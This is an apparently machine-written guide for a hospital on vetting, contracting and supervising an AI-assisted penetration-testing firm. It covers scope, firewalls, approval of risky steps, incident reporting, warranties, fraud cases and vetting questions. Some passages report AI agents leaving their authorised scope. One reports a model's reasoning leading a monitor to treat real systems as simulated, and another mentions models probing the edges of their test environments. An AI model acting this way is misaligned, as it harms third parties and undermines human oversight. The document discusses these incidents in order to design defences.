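The study didn't cover penetration tests, but the remedy is easy enough to try. If the hospital's firm uses a team of agents, it can make one of them responsible for checking each proposed target against the authorised scope. A named person at the firm should still be responsible for that agent. If the hospital asks who is in charge of safety and the firm says the agents check each other, the firm is using an arrangement that didn't reliably work in the study.

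### Written authorisation

Testers have needed written permission since long before AI, because breaking into a computer without it is a crime in many countries. The permission document protects both the testers and the hospital. A firm that uses AI agents can also copy its scope into the agents' instructions.

"Please test our patient portal" would leave an agent a lot of room. A better authorisation might include these terms, invented here as an example:

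> **Systems:** the portal's test server and its database, at the two addresses listed below. Everything else is out of scope, including any system these two connect to.
> **Dates:** 12 to 23 April 2027, weekdays, 09:00 to 17:00 UTC.
> **AI agents:** Claude Mythos 5.2 only, from the firm's workspace for client work, with a tester present.
> **Forbidden:** changing or deleting records; using a password for any other system; sending a message or form to anyone outside the test.
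> **Doubtful cases:** stop and call the hospital's duty officer.

The rule about connected systems matters because a hospital portal may fetch test results from an outside laboratory company. An agent that followed the connection would be attacking a company that hadn't agreed to it, and the hospital can't give permission on that company's behalf. If a software supplier hosts the portal, the hospital also needs the supplier's permission, which it should get before the test begins.

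The person who signs the authorisation must have authority over the systems. A manager in the hospital's marketing department may have ordered the portal, but probably can't authorise anybody to break into it. Whenever the scope changes, the hospital should issue a new written authorisation, because a tester who was given permission to test the billing server only by phone can't prove it if the server then fails.

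### Limits that don't depend on the agent

An agent can misread its instructions or argue its way past them. The firm therefore also needs technical limits that hold whatever the agent concludes. For the portal test, it could set them up like this:

1. The firm runs the agent on a separate machine that holds no other client's data.
2. A firewall lets that machine connect only to the two addresses in the authorisation and to the service that runs the model.
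3. The hospital sets the fictional patients' logins to expire on the last day of the test.
4. The hospital separates the test server from its live systems, so that an agent that takes control of the server can't go any further.

The last step matters because once the agent controls the portal's server, it can try to reach other systems from there, and those connections won't pass through the firm's firewall around the agent's machine.

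Somebody also has to check that the limits work. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, the instructions wrongly stated that there was no internet access. Before the hospital's test starts, a tester can share a screen and try to reach a harmless outside address from the agent's machine, which should fail. This takes a minute and is better evidence than a paragraph about "isolated environments" in the firm's proposal.

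A monitor should rely more on an agent's actions than on its explanations. Anthropic tested one kind of monitor on the Mythos 5 incident and found that it would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated. A rule that compares each target's address with a list is much cruder, but an agent's explanations can't affect the result.

### Approving risky steps and stopping the work

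Some steps are risky even inside the scope. An agent might find a working administrator's password, or a flaw that it can confirm only by making the server restart. The firm should have a person approve each such step before the agent takes it. The false tip in Philadelphia suggests also requiring approval for anything that reaches a person, such as an email, a form or a call to the hospital's help desk. These are ordinary actions for software, but a nurse may act on an invented message about a patient.

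The person approving a step needs to see the target, the exact action and what could break. A long argument from the agent for why the step is safe is less useful because it could mislead the approver, as this kind of argument misled Anthropic's monitor. If the approver can't tell who owns the target, they should refuse until the hospital has confirmed the owner.

Either side should be able to stop the test without asking the other. The firm can shut down the agent and cancel its access keys. The hospital can block the testers' addresses and disable the fictional patients' logins. An agent can do a lot during a five-minute phone call, so the hospital's staff should know they may block first and call afterwards. They can practise this on the first morning.

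The firm can also automate some stops, as Anthropic now does in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company's system blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person when it detects that a model is aggressively probing the edge of its test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. A hospital could ask the firm to respond the same way to any attempt to reach an address outside the authorised scope.

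An abrupt stop can leave behind a test account that still works or a file on the server. The firm should keep a list of everything its agents create during the test so that it can remove it all afterwards, even if the test ends early.

### How soon the client hears about it

Even a lab that searches hard can take months to notice what its models have done. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 records of security exercises and found three of the four incidents. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, among records the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

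A firm with one agent and one client has much less to search, so the hospital can reasonably expect to hear within a day after the firm discovers that a person or an agent has gone outside the scope. If the intrusion is ongoing, the firm should call immediately. The first notice can be short, but it should give the time, the account, the system involved, whether anybody copied or changed data, and what the firm doesn't know yet.

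The duty should cover harmless incidents too. The firm will be tempted not to report an agent that briefly accessed the wrong server and did no damage, but the hospital may know something about that server that the firm doesn't. The duty should also cover incidents at the firm's suppliers and incidents that affect outsiders. If an agent working on the portal test breaks into the laboratory company's system, that company will want to know who sent it, and the hospital should hear about the break-in from the firm before it hears from the laboratory company.

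## What can a client do if a claim proves false or access is withdrawn?

The hospital may learn halfway through its test that the 40-person firm never had a lab's approval to use the model for clients, or that it had approval and lost it. The labs wrote their terms to protect themselves, so the hospital has to get protection through its contract with the firm. The law adds considerable protection for some government and financial clients, but much less for private ones.

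### What the lab can do to the firm

The August addendum that bars firms from sharing Daybreak access also lets OpenAI take any action it considers necessary to protect its services or business. OpenAI can suspend or end a firm's access without a refund, ask for more documents before restoring it, or attach new conditions. OpenAI has sole discretion over these decisions, so it doesn't first have to show that the firm broke a rule.

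The firm must also indemnify OpenAI against claims arising from use that broke the addendum. For example, if the firm's agent broke into the outside laboratory that supplies the portal's test results, and the laboratory won damages from OpenAI, the firm would have to reimburse OpenAI for the damages and its legal fees. The limits on a customer's liability in OpenAI's main contract don't apply to the addendum, so the amount is not capped.

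The hospital would get none of this money, and it could end up worse off if a large claim by OpenAI used up the firm's insurance before the hospital made its own claim. A firm that uses Daybreak should be able to tell the hospital whether it accepted this wording and whether its insurer knows.

Anthropic also has sole discretion to withdraw access over policy violations. A firm can lose access through a clerical mistake too. Red Team Access is limited to 75 users, and every administrator in Anthropic's developer console counts as one. If a firm exceeds the limit, all of its workspaces lose the relaxed safeguards until the count is back to 75 or fewer. A firm with 40 employees is unlikely to have this problem, but a large consultancy could interrupt several clients' tests by adding one user over the limit.

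### Nineteen days in June

A firm can also lose access to a model when neither it nor the lab wants it to. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

A firm that had planned to use one of these models for a two-week test starting on Monday 15 June would have had to finish without it, unless it was among the selected organisations that got Mythos back earlier. The firm's statement about its approval was true when the firm made it, and many contracts excuse a supplier from work that a government order prevents. The client would therefore have had few legal grounds for complaint and could have ended up with no test and no compensation.

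The hospital should therefore agree with the firm in advance what happens if the model disappears. It has three main choices:

- It can wait. This is fine for a routine yearly test, but not if the new portal opens to patients on Monday. The contract should set a date after which the hospital may cancel and get back any money it has paid for unfinished work.
- The testers can carry on by hand. They will probably cover less in the same number of days, so the hospital should list the parts of the portal that they must test first. It should also settle whether the price falls.
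- The firm can switch to another model. The hospital would have to accept that model's data rules, and the firm would need approval to use it for clients if the work is restricted.

Switching models may take longer than a salesperson suggests. A firm new to Anthropic's programme would need Red Team Access and then approval for the service, and the two steps would probably take more than three weeks. A firm that already uses Claude and wants Mythos through a cloud platform must wait about five business days after approval. A firm that applies only when it loses its first model will therefore probably miss the test. An open-weight model on the firm's own servers is harder for a lab or a government to switch off, though it may be less capable.

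If the firm was already using either of the withdrawn models in June, the hospital can ask what the firm did for its clients during those 19 days. A firm that finished its tests by hand has shown that it can work without the model.

Whichever choice the hospital makes, the firm should immediately hand over the findings it already has and a list of what it hasn't tested. Otherwise the hospital might wait three weeks to hear about a flaw the testers found on the first day.

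### Putting the claims into the contract

The firm states on its website that it is verified for cyber work and monitors all model use. The hospital may not be able to rely on either statement once it signs a contract. Many standard contracts contain an "entire agreement" clause, under which the signed document replaces everything the two sides said before. Some also make the client confirm that it didn't rely on any earlier statement. Any claim that matters to the hospital should therefore appear in the contract.

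The law firm Ward and Smith's *Pre-Contract Due Diligence and Operational Safeguards for AI Vendor Engagements* recommends turning each finding from the client's checks into a contract term. For example, the contract could require the supplier to close a security gap the client found, or give the client the right to approve subcontractors if one raised concerns.

For the lab's approval, the most useful term is a warranty, a promise that a fact is true. It might look like this invented example, which a lawyer would need to adapt:

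> The Supplier warrants that, on the date of this contract and on the first day of the test, it holds Anthropic's Red Team Access and Anthropic's approval to provide customers with the service named in Schedule 1, both under the account named there. If either approval changes or ends, the Supplier will tell the Client within one working day and will stop using the model for any work that needs that approval. If the warranty is untrue, the Client may end the contract and need not pay for work that depended on the approval.

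The first paragraph names the service because Anthropic approves each service separately. It contains no promise that the approval will last, since a careful firm won't guarantee something Anthropic controls. The second paragraph covers the risk of losing approval.

The third paragraph matters because a client normally has to prove a loss to get damages. If the firm tested the portal well but without approval, the hospital still has the report it paid for, and a court might decide that the hospital lost almost nothing. It is easier to agree on the consequence beforehand, but it should bear some relation to the harm, because courts may refuse to enforce a sum that serves only as a punishment. If the firm's partner status affected the hospital's choice, the hospital can use a similar warranty to cover that status.

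### What OpenAI asks of its own suppliers

If a small firm objects that a hospital's demands are excessive, the hospital can compare them with OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures*, the terms OpenAI published for its own suppliers, last updated in June 2025.

| Subject | What OpenAI requires | What the hospital could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Written notice within 48 hours, even if the incident is only suspected | Notice within a day, and a call at once if the incident is still going on |
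| Logs | Audit logs on request, with each privileged action linked to a named person | The log of model use for its own test, without raw output |
| Subcontractors | Written contracts with security terms at least as strict; names and countries of critical ones on request | The same, plus a right to approve anyone who will handle its data |
| Changes | Advance notice of material changes to systems, suppliers or data flows | The same, plus notice of any change in the lab's approval |
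| Outside audit | A yearly audit against a standard such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | The full report, with the testing team in scope |
| Inspection | A right to check records and premises during the contract and for a year afterwards | The same right, limited to records of its own test |
| Departing staff | Logins switched off within one business day | The same for testers who leave the project |
| Deletion | Data deleted or returned when the contract ends; backups on the supplier's own schedule | Deletion, with a fixed date for backups |
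| Costs of an incident | Repayment of certain costs if the supplier's breach of these terms caused it, up to the contract's limit | The same, with a higher limit for leaked findings |

These are the demands of a very large customer, and not every supplier may accept them. Some would make little sense for the hospital's firm. For instance, OpenAI wants round-the-clock video surveillance wherever a supplier stores its data, which is a lot to ask of a tester who works from home. But most of the terms in the table are easy for a well-run firm to meet. The hospital can show OpenAI's page to a firm that says nobody agrees to report incidents within 48 hours.

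OpenAI's general supplier terms also don't cover a lab's approval, the model version or what happens if the model becomes unavailable. The hospital has to add terms for these itself.

Ward and Smith advises clients to ask whether prompts count as the client's data and whether the client can get them back. With a managed service, the hospital should make sure the prompts count as its data, since they describe its flaws. But the firm might break Anthropic's rule on raw output if it returns complete transcripts, so the hospital can instead ask the firm to delete them and confirm the date in writing.

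The right to inspect could conflict with the same rule. The hospital can avoid a dispute by stating that an inspector will see the log, the access settings and the records of who approved risky steps, and that the firm will ask Anthropic before showing anything more.

The hospital may persuade the firm to accept strict terms and impose them on a freelance subcontractor, but a 40-person firm probably can't make Anthropic or OpenAI accept them. Ward and Smith warns that a client's data may be subject to the model provider's terms unless the supplier has negotiated better ones. If the lab may keep flagged prompts for two years, the firm shouldn't promise that "all subcontractors" will delete the hospital's data within a week. A contract that states the lab's actual retention period is more useful to the hospital.

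### How much the firm could actually pay

Suppose the test costs $40,000 and the firm's standard terms limit its liability to the fee. If someone stole the report, broke into the hospital and caused $2 million of damage, the hospital could recover at most $40,000, or 2 percent of its loss.

The hospital can ask for a higher liability limit for the worst cases, such as leaked findings or an attack on a system outside the authorised scope, and for no limit if the firm deliberately deceived it. In return, the firm will probably want the hospital to accept the risk of an accidental outage during authorised work. This is fair because even a careful tester sometimes crashes a server.

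A higher limit helps only if the firm can pay, and a small firm usually can't find $2 million without insurance. The hospital should ask for a current insurance certificate and put three questions to the insurer or broker:

- Does the policy cover damage by an AI agent that acted without a person's approval?
- Does it cover the firm's freelancers?
- Would a claim by OpenAI under its indemnity reduce the amount left for the hospital?

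The answer to the third question may be bad for the firm. Liability policies often exclude debts that a company owes only because it agreed to them in a contract. If the firm's policy does, OpenAI's claim wouldn't use up the insurance, but the firm would have to pay OpenAI from its own funds and might not survive.

The firm may also be sold or close. Ward and Smith points out that AI suppliers are often bought or fail, and suggests letting a contract be transferred under defined conditions. The hospital could let a buyer take over the contract as long as the buyer keeps the same testers, accepts the same terms and shows that the lab has approved it. If the firm closes, the hospital will want the firm's findings in a format that another testing company can use.

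### When a claim turns out to be false

An honest firm can make a false claim by mistake. For example, if it doesn't replace its old access keys before Anthropic's rules change on 15 December, it could lose the use of Defense Access while its website still advertises it. The firm can fix that quickly. But a firm that sent the hospital an altered PDF has lied, and the hospital has no good reason to trust the firm's other answers, including what it says about the portal.

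Either way, the hospital should first stop the part of the test that depended on the claim and disable the testers' logins. It should then tell the firm in writing to keep all its records, because the contract may require the firm to delete everything when the work ends, including the evidence.

The hospital still needs to fix the flaws the firm reported, because a hole in the portal is just as dangerous if an unapproved model found it. The hospital should worry more about the parts the firm called safe, and could hire another firm to repeat a sample of the tests of those parts.

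If the firm used a different model from the one it named, the hospital has to find out which company received its data and how long that company keeps prompts. If the prompts contained real patients' records, the hospital may also have to notify the patients or a regulator.

The hospital can report the firm to the lab, which may remove it from its programme, or to the certifier whose logo the firm misused. A report could protect the firm's other clients, but it won't get the hospital its money back.

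### False promises to the US government

The US government has a stronger remedy than most clients. The False Claims Act lets the government recover money from contractors that knowingly submit false claims for payment. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The Justice Department began using the law against contractors with poor cybersecurity in 2022, according to Starks (2026) in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*.

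In November 2026 Johnson Controls, which sells heating and air-conditioning systems, and two of its subsidiaries agreed to pay $5 million in a settlement. They had contracts with NASA and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Justice. Prosecutors alleged that between January 2018 and August 2025 the companies failed to control access to protected information, keep a proper security plan, or document and carry out plans to fix known weaknesses, according to WSB-TV's *$5 million settlement reached after company allegedly failed to protect sensitive government* (2026).

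Ten days earlier, two subsidiaries of the manufacturer Ingersoll Rand, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, had settled for $13 million. The government alleged that they billed the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA while knowing that they hadn't met the contracts' security requirements. The alleged failures included storing sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards. Ingersoll Rand settled without admitting liability. It said it had inherited the problem when it bought ILC Dover in June 2024 and had fixed it by October. Policy Authority's *Cyber Settlements Put Audit Trails Under Scrutiny* notes that no court found Johnson Controls liable either.

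Other settlements show the range:

- Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over a single defence contract, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026).
- Raytheon, its parent company RTX and the security company Nightwing agreed to pay $8.4 million. The alleged conduct ended in 2021, and RTX sold the business that became part of Nightwing only in 2024, according to the Justice Department. A company that buys a testing firm may therefore have to answer for promises it never made.
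- Guidehouse, a consultancy, paid $7.6 million, and Nan McKay and Associates paid $3.7 million, over a promise to provide a secure environment for online housing-aid applications, according to Robinson & Cole's *Legal Update*. This case is closest to the hospital's, because both companies were selling a service.

In both November cases, the information came from company insiders. Kelly Vance, who had managed Johnson Controls' data security governance programme, will receive $850,000, or 17 percent of the settlement. Philip Root, a former director of cybersecurity at ILC, will receive $2.35 million, about 18 percent. Insiders like these can see that a security plan is out of date long before a client can. An employee who watches a testing firm lie to a private hospital can't expect such a reward. The hospital can make a warning a little more likely by giving each tester a contact at the hospital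 and stating in the contract that the firm's confidentiality rules don't prevent testers from reporting a problem.

Individuals can also face criminal charges. In December 2025 a grand jury indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at a government contractor, over claims about the security of a cloud platform that the Army used. The Justice Department alleges in *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025) that Hillmer said the platform had the controls required for sensitive government data, despite repeated warnings that it lacked some of them, including access controls, logging and monitoring. The indictment doesn't name the contractor, but Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform’s security* (2025) identified it as Accenture Federal Services.

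Hillmer faces two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit. Wire fraud, the most serious charge, carries up to 20 years in prison. These are allegations, and Hillmer is presumed innocent.

Prosecutors allege that Hillmer told others to hide the true state of the system from outside assessors during tests and demonstrations. If so, even a live demonstration can mislead a trained assessor, so the hospital shouldn't treat a shared screen as conclusive.

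### Licences and sector rules

Britain and the United States have no general licence for penetration testers, so almost anyone can start a testing company. Since 2022, Singapore's Cybersecurity Act has required firms and freelancers to hold a licence to sell penetration testing or to monitor the security of other organisations' systems. Working without one can lead to a fine of up to S$50,000, two years in prison, or both, and an unlicensed firm can't sue a client for its fee. Licensed firms must keep records of their jobs for at least three years.

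The regulator publishes a list of licence holders, so a client in Singapore can check within minutes whether a firm is licensed. The licence shows that the regulator considered the people who run the firm fit to run it, but it doesn't measure the testers' skill.

A 2025 amendment to the EU's Cybersecurity Act allows EU-wide certificates for managed security services, which include penetration testing and help responding to cyberattacks. Before any certificates can be issued, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has to draft a scheme and the European Commission has to adopt it. Certification is voluntary unless another law makes it compulsory. A firm that calls itself "EU-certified" for penetration testing should be able to name the adopted scheme and the body that issued its certificate.

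Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU must follow stricter rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA requires their contracts with technology suppliers to cover subcontracting, where data is stored, the return of data and help with incidents. If the supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the client rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and must include an exit plan with a transition period.

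These contract rules may not cover a single penetration test, because DORA defines technology services as those provided on an ongoing basis. They are much more likely to cover a firm that monitors a bank's network all year. DORA also has separate rules for the realistic attack tests that regulators require of some large financial firms. External testers who carry out these tests need suitable skills and reputation, outside assurance that they manage risk well, and insurance against misconduct and negligence.

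Most of these duties fall on the bank, which has to write them into its contracts, but the hospital can still benefit from them. If the firm already monitors a European bank's network, it has probably accepted audit rights and an exit plan, so it will find it hard to argue that it can't offer a hospital similar terms.

### Where a private client has only its contract

In the United States, HIPAA also requires a special contract with the firm if its testers will handle real patients' records for the hospital. The firm must then report a breach of those records within 60 days at most, but the hospital still needs its own, much shorter deadline. HIPAA protects only patient data, so it may not apply to a leaked list of security flaws that contains no patient details.

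A furniture maker or other private company with no such data has even less to rely on. The False Claims Act doesn't protect its money, DORA doesn't apply to it, and in most countries no regulator licenses its testers. It can sue for fraud or misrepresentation if the firm lied to get the work, but it would have to prove what the firm said and that it relied on the statement, and an entire agreement clause could make that harder. It has only its contract to rely on for almost everything else, including late notice, missing logs and loss of access to the model.

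Suing to enforce even a good contract for a $40,000 test could easily cost more than the test, so a client is usually better off holding back part of the fee than trying to recover it later. It could pay half when the firm delivers its report and the rest once the firm has handed over the log, retested the repaired flaws and confirmed in writing that it has deleted the data.

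## Which questions should a client ask, and how should it weigh the answers?

The hospital can use 14 questions to cover the 40-person firm's four claims and the main risks the firm didn't mention. A client that sent hundreds of questions couldn't check many of the answers and probably wouldn't read them all. The hospital should decide before the meeting what evidence would satisfy it on each question, because a confident salesperson can make a weak answer sound adequate.

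### Fourteen questions

| | Question | Evidence that would settle it | An answer that should worry the client | What the firm may fairly refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has the lab approved this service for use on clients? | A dated approval that names the service and the account, opened live in the lab's portal | "We're verified", with no tier, date or service | Prices, other clients' names, its other services |
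| 2 | Which models and AI tools will receive our data? | A list with versions, hosts and retention periods, which the firm's usage records later match | "Whatever works best on the day" | Its own prompts and methods |
| 3 | What do you gain if we buy a lab's products? | A signed disclosure that covers the firm's whole group | "Nothing, we're just partners" | What it earns from other clients |
| 4 | Which audit or certificate covers the people who will test our portal? | The certificate's scope statement, or the full SOC 2 report | A logo, or a certificate in another company's name | Sending the report before the client signs a confidentiality agreement |
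| 5 | Who will do the work, and who employs them? | Names, employers and the list of users in the workspace | "Our global team" | The results of background checks |
| 6 | Where will you keep our findings, and when will you delete them? | A list of every service that holds them, with dates for backups and flagged prompts | "We don't keep anything" | Detailed plans of its own network |
| 7 | Who reads the alerts about your testers' use of the model? | An account of the last alert, with names removed | "We've never had one" | The other client's name and prompts |
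| 8 | Can we check the log of our own test? | A sample log beforehand, then entries that match the client's network records | "Our logs are internal" | Raw model output, entries about other clients |
| 9 | What stops an agent from leaving the authorised scope? | A blocked connection, shown live | "It knows not to" | Its full firewall settings |
| 10 | Who approves risky steps, and how can we stop the test? | A named person for each shift, and a practice stop | "The agents check each other" | Asking permission for every harmless request |
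| 11 | How do you confirm that a flaw is real? | A redacted report, and the results of a paid trial | "The AI doesn't make mistakes" | Unredacted reports for other clients |
| 12 | When did a test last go wrong, and how soon did you tell the client? | A dated account and, if possible, a call with that client | "We can't discuss incidents at all" | Names, and details that a contract keeps confidential |
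| 13 | What happens if you lose the model halfway through? | A written fallback plan | "That can't happen" | A guarantee that the lab or a government won't withdraw it |
| 14 | How much could you pay if you caused damage? | A current insurance certificate, confirmed with the broker | "Our liability is the fee", with no room to negotiate | Unlimited liability for honest mistakes |

Few of these questions have a yes-or-no answer. IAPP's *Don't just check yes* describes an insurance dispute in which a policyholder had ticked "yes" to questions such as whether it replaced factory default settings. IAPP argues that the answers may have been accurate but didn't show what the company did. A testing firm might also answer yes to "Do you monitor model use?" because someone looks briefly at a dashboard once a month.

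Vague answers to the question about approval are the most suspicious. SecurityWeek's *Frontier AI* warns that working with AI labs has become a status symbol in the security industry and that some vendors claim relationships they may not have. It advises clients to press vendors on exactly whom they work with and what they do together.

The hospital should also weigh what the firm refuses to share. A firm that offers it another hospital's unredacted test report will probably show this hospital's report to the next client. A good firm refuses to share such a report and offers an alternative, such as a redacted copy or a call with a client who has agreed to talk. The hospital should worry if the firm refuses and offers no alternative, particularly when the question is about the hospital's own test.

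The hospital can email the questions about approval, models, certificates and staff to every firm it is considering, and save the rest for the one or two it likes best. It should repeat the relevant questions when something changes, for example if a firm starts using a new model version or a new freelancer in March before a test in April. ISACA's *Enhancing Third-Party Risk Management* points out that many clients look at a supplier's own suppliers only at the start or once a year, although those can change at any time.

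### Why a record is worth more than a yes

In this example with invented numbers, 1,000 firms claim that a lab has approved them to use a restricted model for clients, and 700 of them have the approval. The hospital asks each firm whether it is approved. Every approved firm says yes, but so do 80 percent of the others, because they misunderstand the rules or hope nobody will check.

The hospital then asks each firm for a dated approval that names the service. Ninety-five percent of the approved firms can produce one, as can 5 percent of the others, perhaps by altering a document.

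| What the firm does | Approved firms | Other firms | Chance that such a firm is approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes | 700 | 240 | 700 / 940 = 74% |
| Produces the dated approval | 665 | 15 | 665 / 680 = 98% |
| Can't produce it | 35 | 285 | 35 / 320 = 11% |

Before asking, the hospital would have put the chance that the firm has approval at 70 percent. A yes raises it to only 74 percent, because firms without approval say yes nearly as often as firms with it. The record is much better evidence, because approved firms are 19 times as likely as the others to produce it.

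If a firm can't produce the record, the chance that it is approved falls to 11 percent. That is low enough for the hospital to stop, but 35 honest firms can't produce the record either. They may have lost an email, or the one employee with access to the portal may be on holiday, so it is reasonable to give the firm a week before rejecting it.

These results depend on how hard the record is to fake. If 30 percent of the unapproved firms could make a convincing PDF, 90 of them would produce one, and the record would raise the chance to only 88 percent. The hospital should therefore prefer to watch somebody open the approval in the lab's portal.

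More statements from the same firm add very little evidence. If a firm says it is approved on its website, through its salesperson and in its questionnaire answers, the hospital has one claim repeated three times. Whoever filled in the questionnaire may have copied the answer from the website.

### How much vetting does the job need?

How much effort a client puts into vetting should depend mainly on what the provider will be able to read, use or change. A hospital that put all 14 questions to a freelancer reviewing 500 lines of code would waste both their time.

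*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, includes a useful matrix for rating security risks. Each row is a kind of access to an AI model, such as sending it prompts or changing its internal settings, and each column is a risk, such as theft of the model or a stolen login. The paper rates a risk high if an attack would be much harder without that access, medium if the access helps an attacker but isn't the main route, and low if the access contributes only indirectly.

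The matrix is meant to protect a lab's closed model from the outside evaluators who test it, whereas the hospital has to protect its own systems from the people testing them. Hurel and colleagues developed the matrix through workshops and consultations with 39 experts, with support from Google, and call the ratings "merely indicative". So a client should borrow the method but work out its own ratings.

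Two of their conclusions apply fairly directly to the hospital. They consider it riskier to let someone change a model's internals than to let them read those internals, and a tester who can change patient records is likewise more dangerous than one who can only look at code. They also found that stolen logins and access that outlasts the job worsen other risks, whatever kind of access an evaluator has. So the hospital should make every tester's login expire automatically, even on a small job.

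The next table applies Hurel and colleagues' definitions of high, medium and low to three jobs the hospital might buy. They didn't assess these jobs, and the ratings and times are rough judgements for this example.

| | Code review by staff using a standard model | Managed service with a restricted model | Autonomous testing of live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider touches | A copy of the source code | A test server and a list of proven flaws | Systems that patients and staff are using |
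| Leak of code or findings | High | High | High |
| Stolen login | Low | Medium | High |
| Access that outlasts the job | Low | Medium | High |
| Unwanted changes to records or services | Low | Medium | High |
| Questions to ask | 2, 4, 5 and 6 | All 14 | All 14, with a live demonstration for 8, 9 and 10 |
| Trial | None | Three days on a copy of the system | A longer trial on a copy, then a supervised start |
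| The client's own time | An afternoon | Two or three days | A week or more, and approval from senior management |

All three jobs carry a high risk of a leak because every provider has to hold something worth stealing. The code review is still the safest, since the hospital can remove passwords from the code before sending it and the reviewer has no access to the network.

The ratings for the managed service apply only if the hospital has separated the test server from its live systems. If it hasn't, the job belongs in the last column. So does any job in which the provider gets an administrator's password to live systems, even if its staff use a chatbot that anyone can buy. A restricted model makes the question about approval more important, but a careless person with a standard model and too much access can do the hospital just as much damage.

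The hospital should also watch for growth in the job's scope. A firm hired to review code may ask in the second week for a login to the portal "to confirm a few things". The request may be sensible, but it moves the job into another column, so the hospital should ask that column's remaining questions before agreeing.

### Do the answers predict breaches?

Cloud Security Alliance's *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk* (2025) makes the usual criticisms of questionnaires, that the answers describe a single moment and that clients have to take suppliers at their word.

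Many people who use questionnaires seem to distrust the answers. In RiskRecon and Cyentia's *State of 3rd Party Risk 2020*, only 34 percent of the risk managers surveyed said they believed suppliers' answers, and 14 percent were confident that suppliers met their security requirements. Yet 81 percent of firms reported that at least three quarters of their suppliers passed without any exception, according to RiskRecon. This suggests that the questionnaires screen out few suppliers.

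Critics of questionnaires often sell a competing product. RiskRecon, which Mastercard owns, and SecurityScorecard both sell security ratings, which are scores they calculate by scanning a supplier's systems from the internet. SecurityScorecard's e-book *The Questionnaire Trap* (2026) attacks questionnaires as bureaucracy. These critics may still be right, but a client should compare the evidence for ratings with the evidence for questionnaires.

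The most detailed figures on questionnaires come from *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan's analysis of its own data. The broker matched companies' answers about their security with US insurance claims and incident notices from the year ending in November 2021. For each question, it divided the chance of an incident among companies that answered no by the chance among those that answered yes.

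The highest ratio was 5.58, for a question about whether the company's software automatically enforces secure settings. Companies that said no were more than five times as likely to have an incident as those that said yes. But 96 percent of companies said yes. If both figures describe the same companies, those that said yes had a risk only about 15 percent below average, while the few that said no had nearly five times the average risk. The question is therefore useful mainly for identifying the few suppliers that answer no.

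A question that fewer companies can answer yes to is better for telling them apart. Only 24 percent aimed to fix high-severity flaws within seven days, and companies without that goal were 2.19 times as likely to have an incident as those with it. By the same calculation, a company that answers yes would have about half the average risk of an incident.

Answers about multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, were less useful one at a time. Marsh McLennan asked three questions about where companies used it and got ratios of 1.25, 0.85 and 0.84. For the last two, companies that said yes had slightly more incidents. Companies that said yes to all three did better, with a ratio of 1.44. Marsh's update, *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), also links fuller use of a control to fewer breaches. Each extra 25 percent of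 computers with intrusion-detection software was associated with a further 10 percent fall in the likelihood of a breach. The hospital should therefore ask how many of the firm's laptops, including those of freelancers, have a given control.

These are correlations, and they may mislead in either direction. Well-run companies tend to have many controls at once, so Marsh McLennan can't credit one control with the whole difference. Companies also buy more protection after an attack, so data often show more attacks where there is more investment in security. Gandal, Moore and colleagues note this problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, which studied Israeli firms with funding from the US National Science Foundation, and they had to use a statistical technique to separate cause from effect. A supplier with an impressive list of new controls may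 have bought them after a breach, which is one reason to ask when a test last went wrong.

The people who answered Marsh McLennan's questions also had a reason to be careful, because a false answer can endanger an insurance claim. A firm trying to win a $40,000 contract may be less careful, so its answers could predict less.

### What outside ratings add

A rating doesn't depend on the supplier's honesty, and there is some evidence that it predicts breaches. Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* covers about 12,000 organisations between 2018 and 2021. Bitsight, which sells the ratings, supplied the ratings for the study, and Marsh McLennan compared them with its own incident records, which it didn't show to Bitsight. Organisations in the lowest band were 4.8 times as likely to have an incident as those in the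 highest, and those in the second-lowest band were 3.2 times as likely. The top two bands differed by only 10 percent.

Incidents were rare overall, at 2.35 percent a year. The best-rated organisations must have had a lower rate than that, so the worst-rated can't have had more than about 11 incidents per 100 organisations a year. A client that rejected every supplier in the lowest band would therefore mostly reject suppliers that would not have had a recorded incident that year. Rejecting them might still be sensible if other suppliers could do the job equally well.

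*Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026) cites breach ratios that the rating companies themselves publish. Bitsight says companies at or below 400 on its scale are five times as likely to suffer a publicly disclosed breach as those at or above 700. SecurityScorecard puts the ratio between its F and A grades at 13.8. Hanad and colleagues write that the meaning and validity of such ratings "remain debated".

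One reason is that the companies disagree with each other. Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management*, asked ten rating companies to assess their own university and got reports from four. On a common scale, FICO gave it 57 percent, Bitsight 60 to 63, RiskRecon 68 and ComplyScore 80. ComplyScore's was only an initial score, and one university is too small a sample to judge the industry. But clients that bought different ratings could have formed very different impressions of the university.

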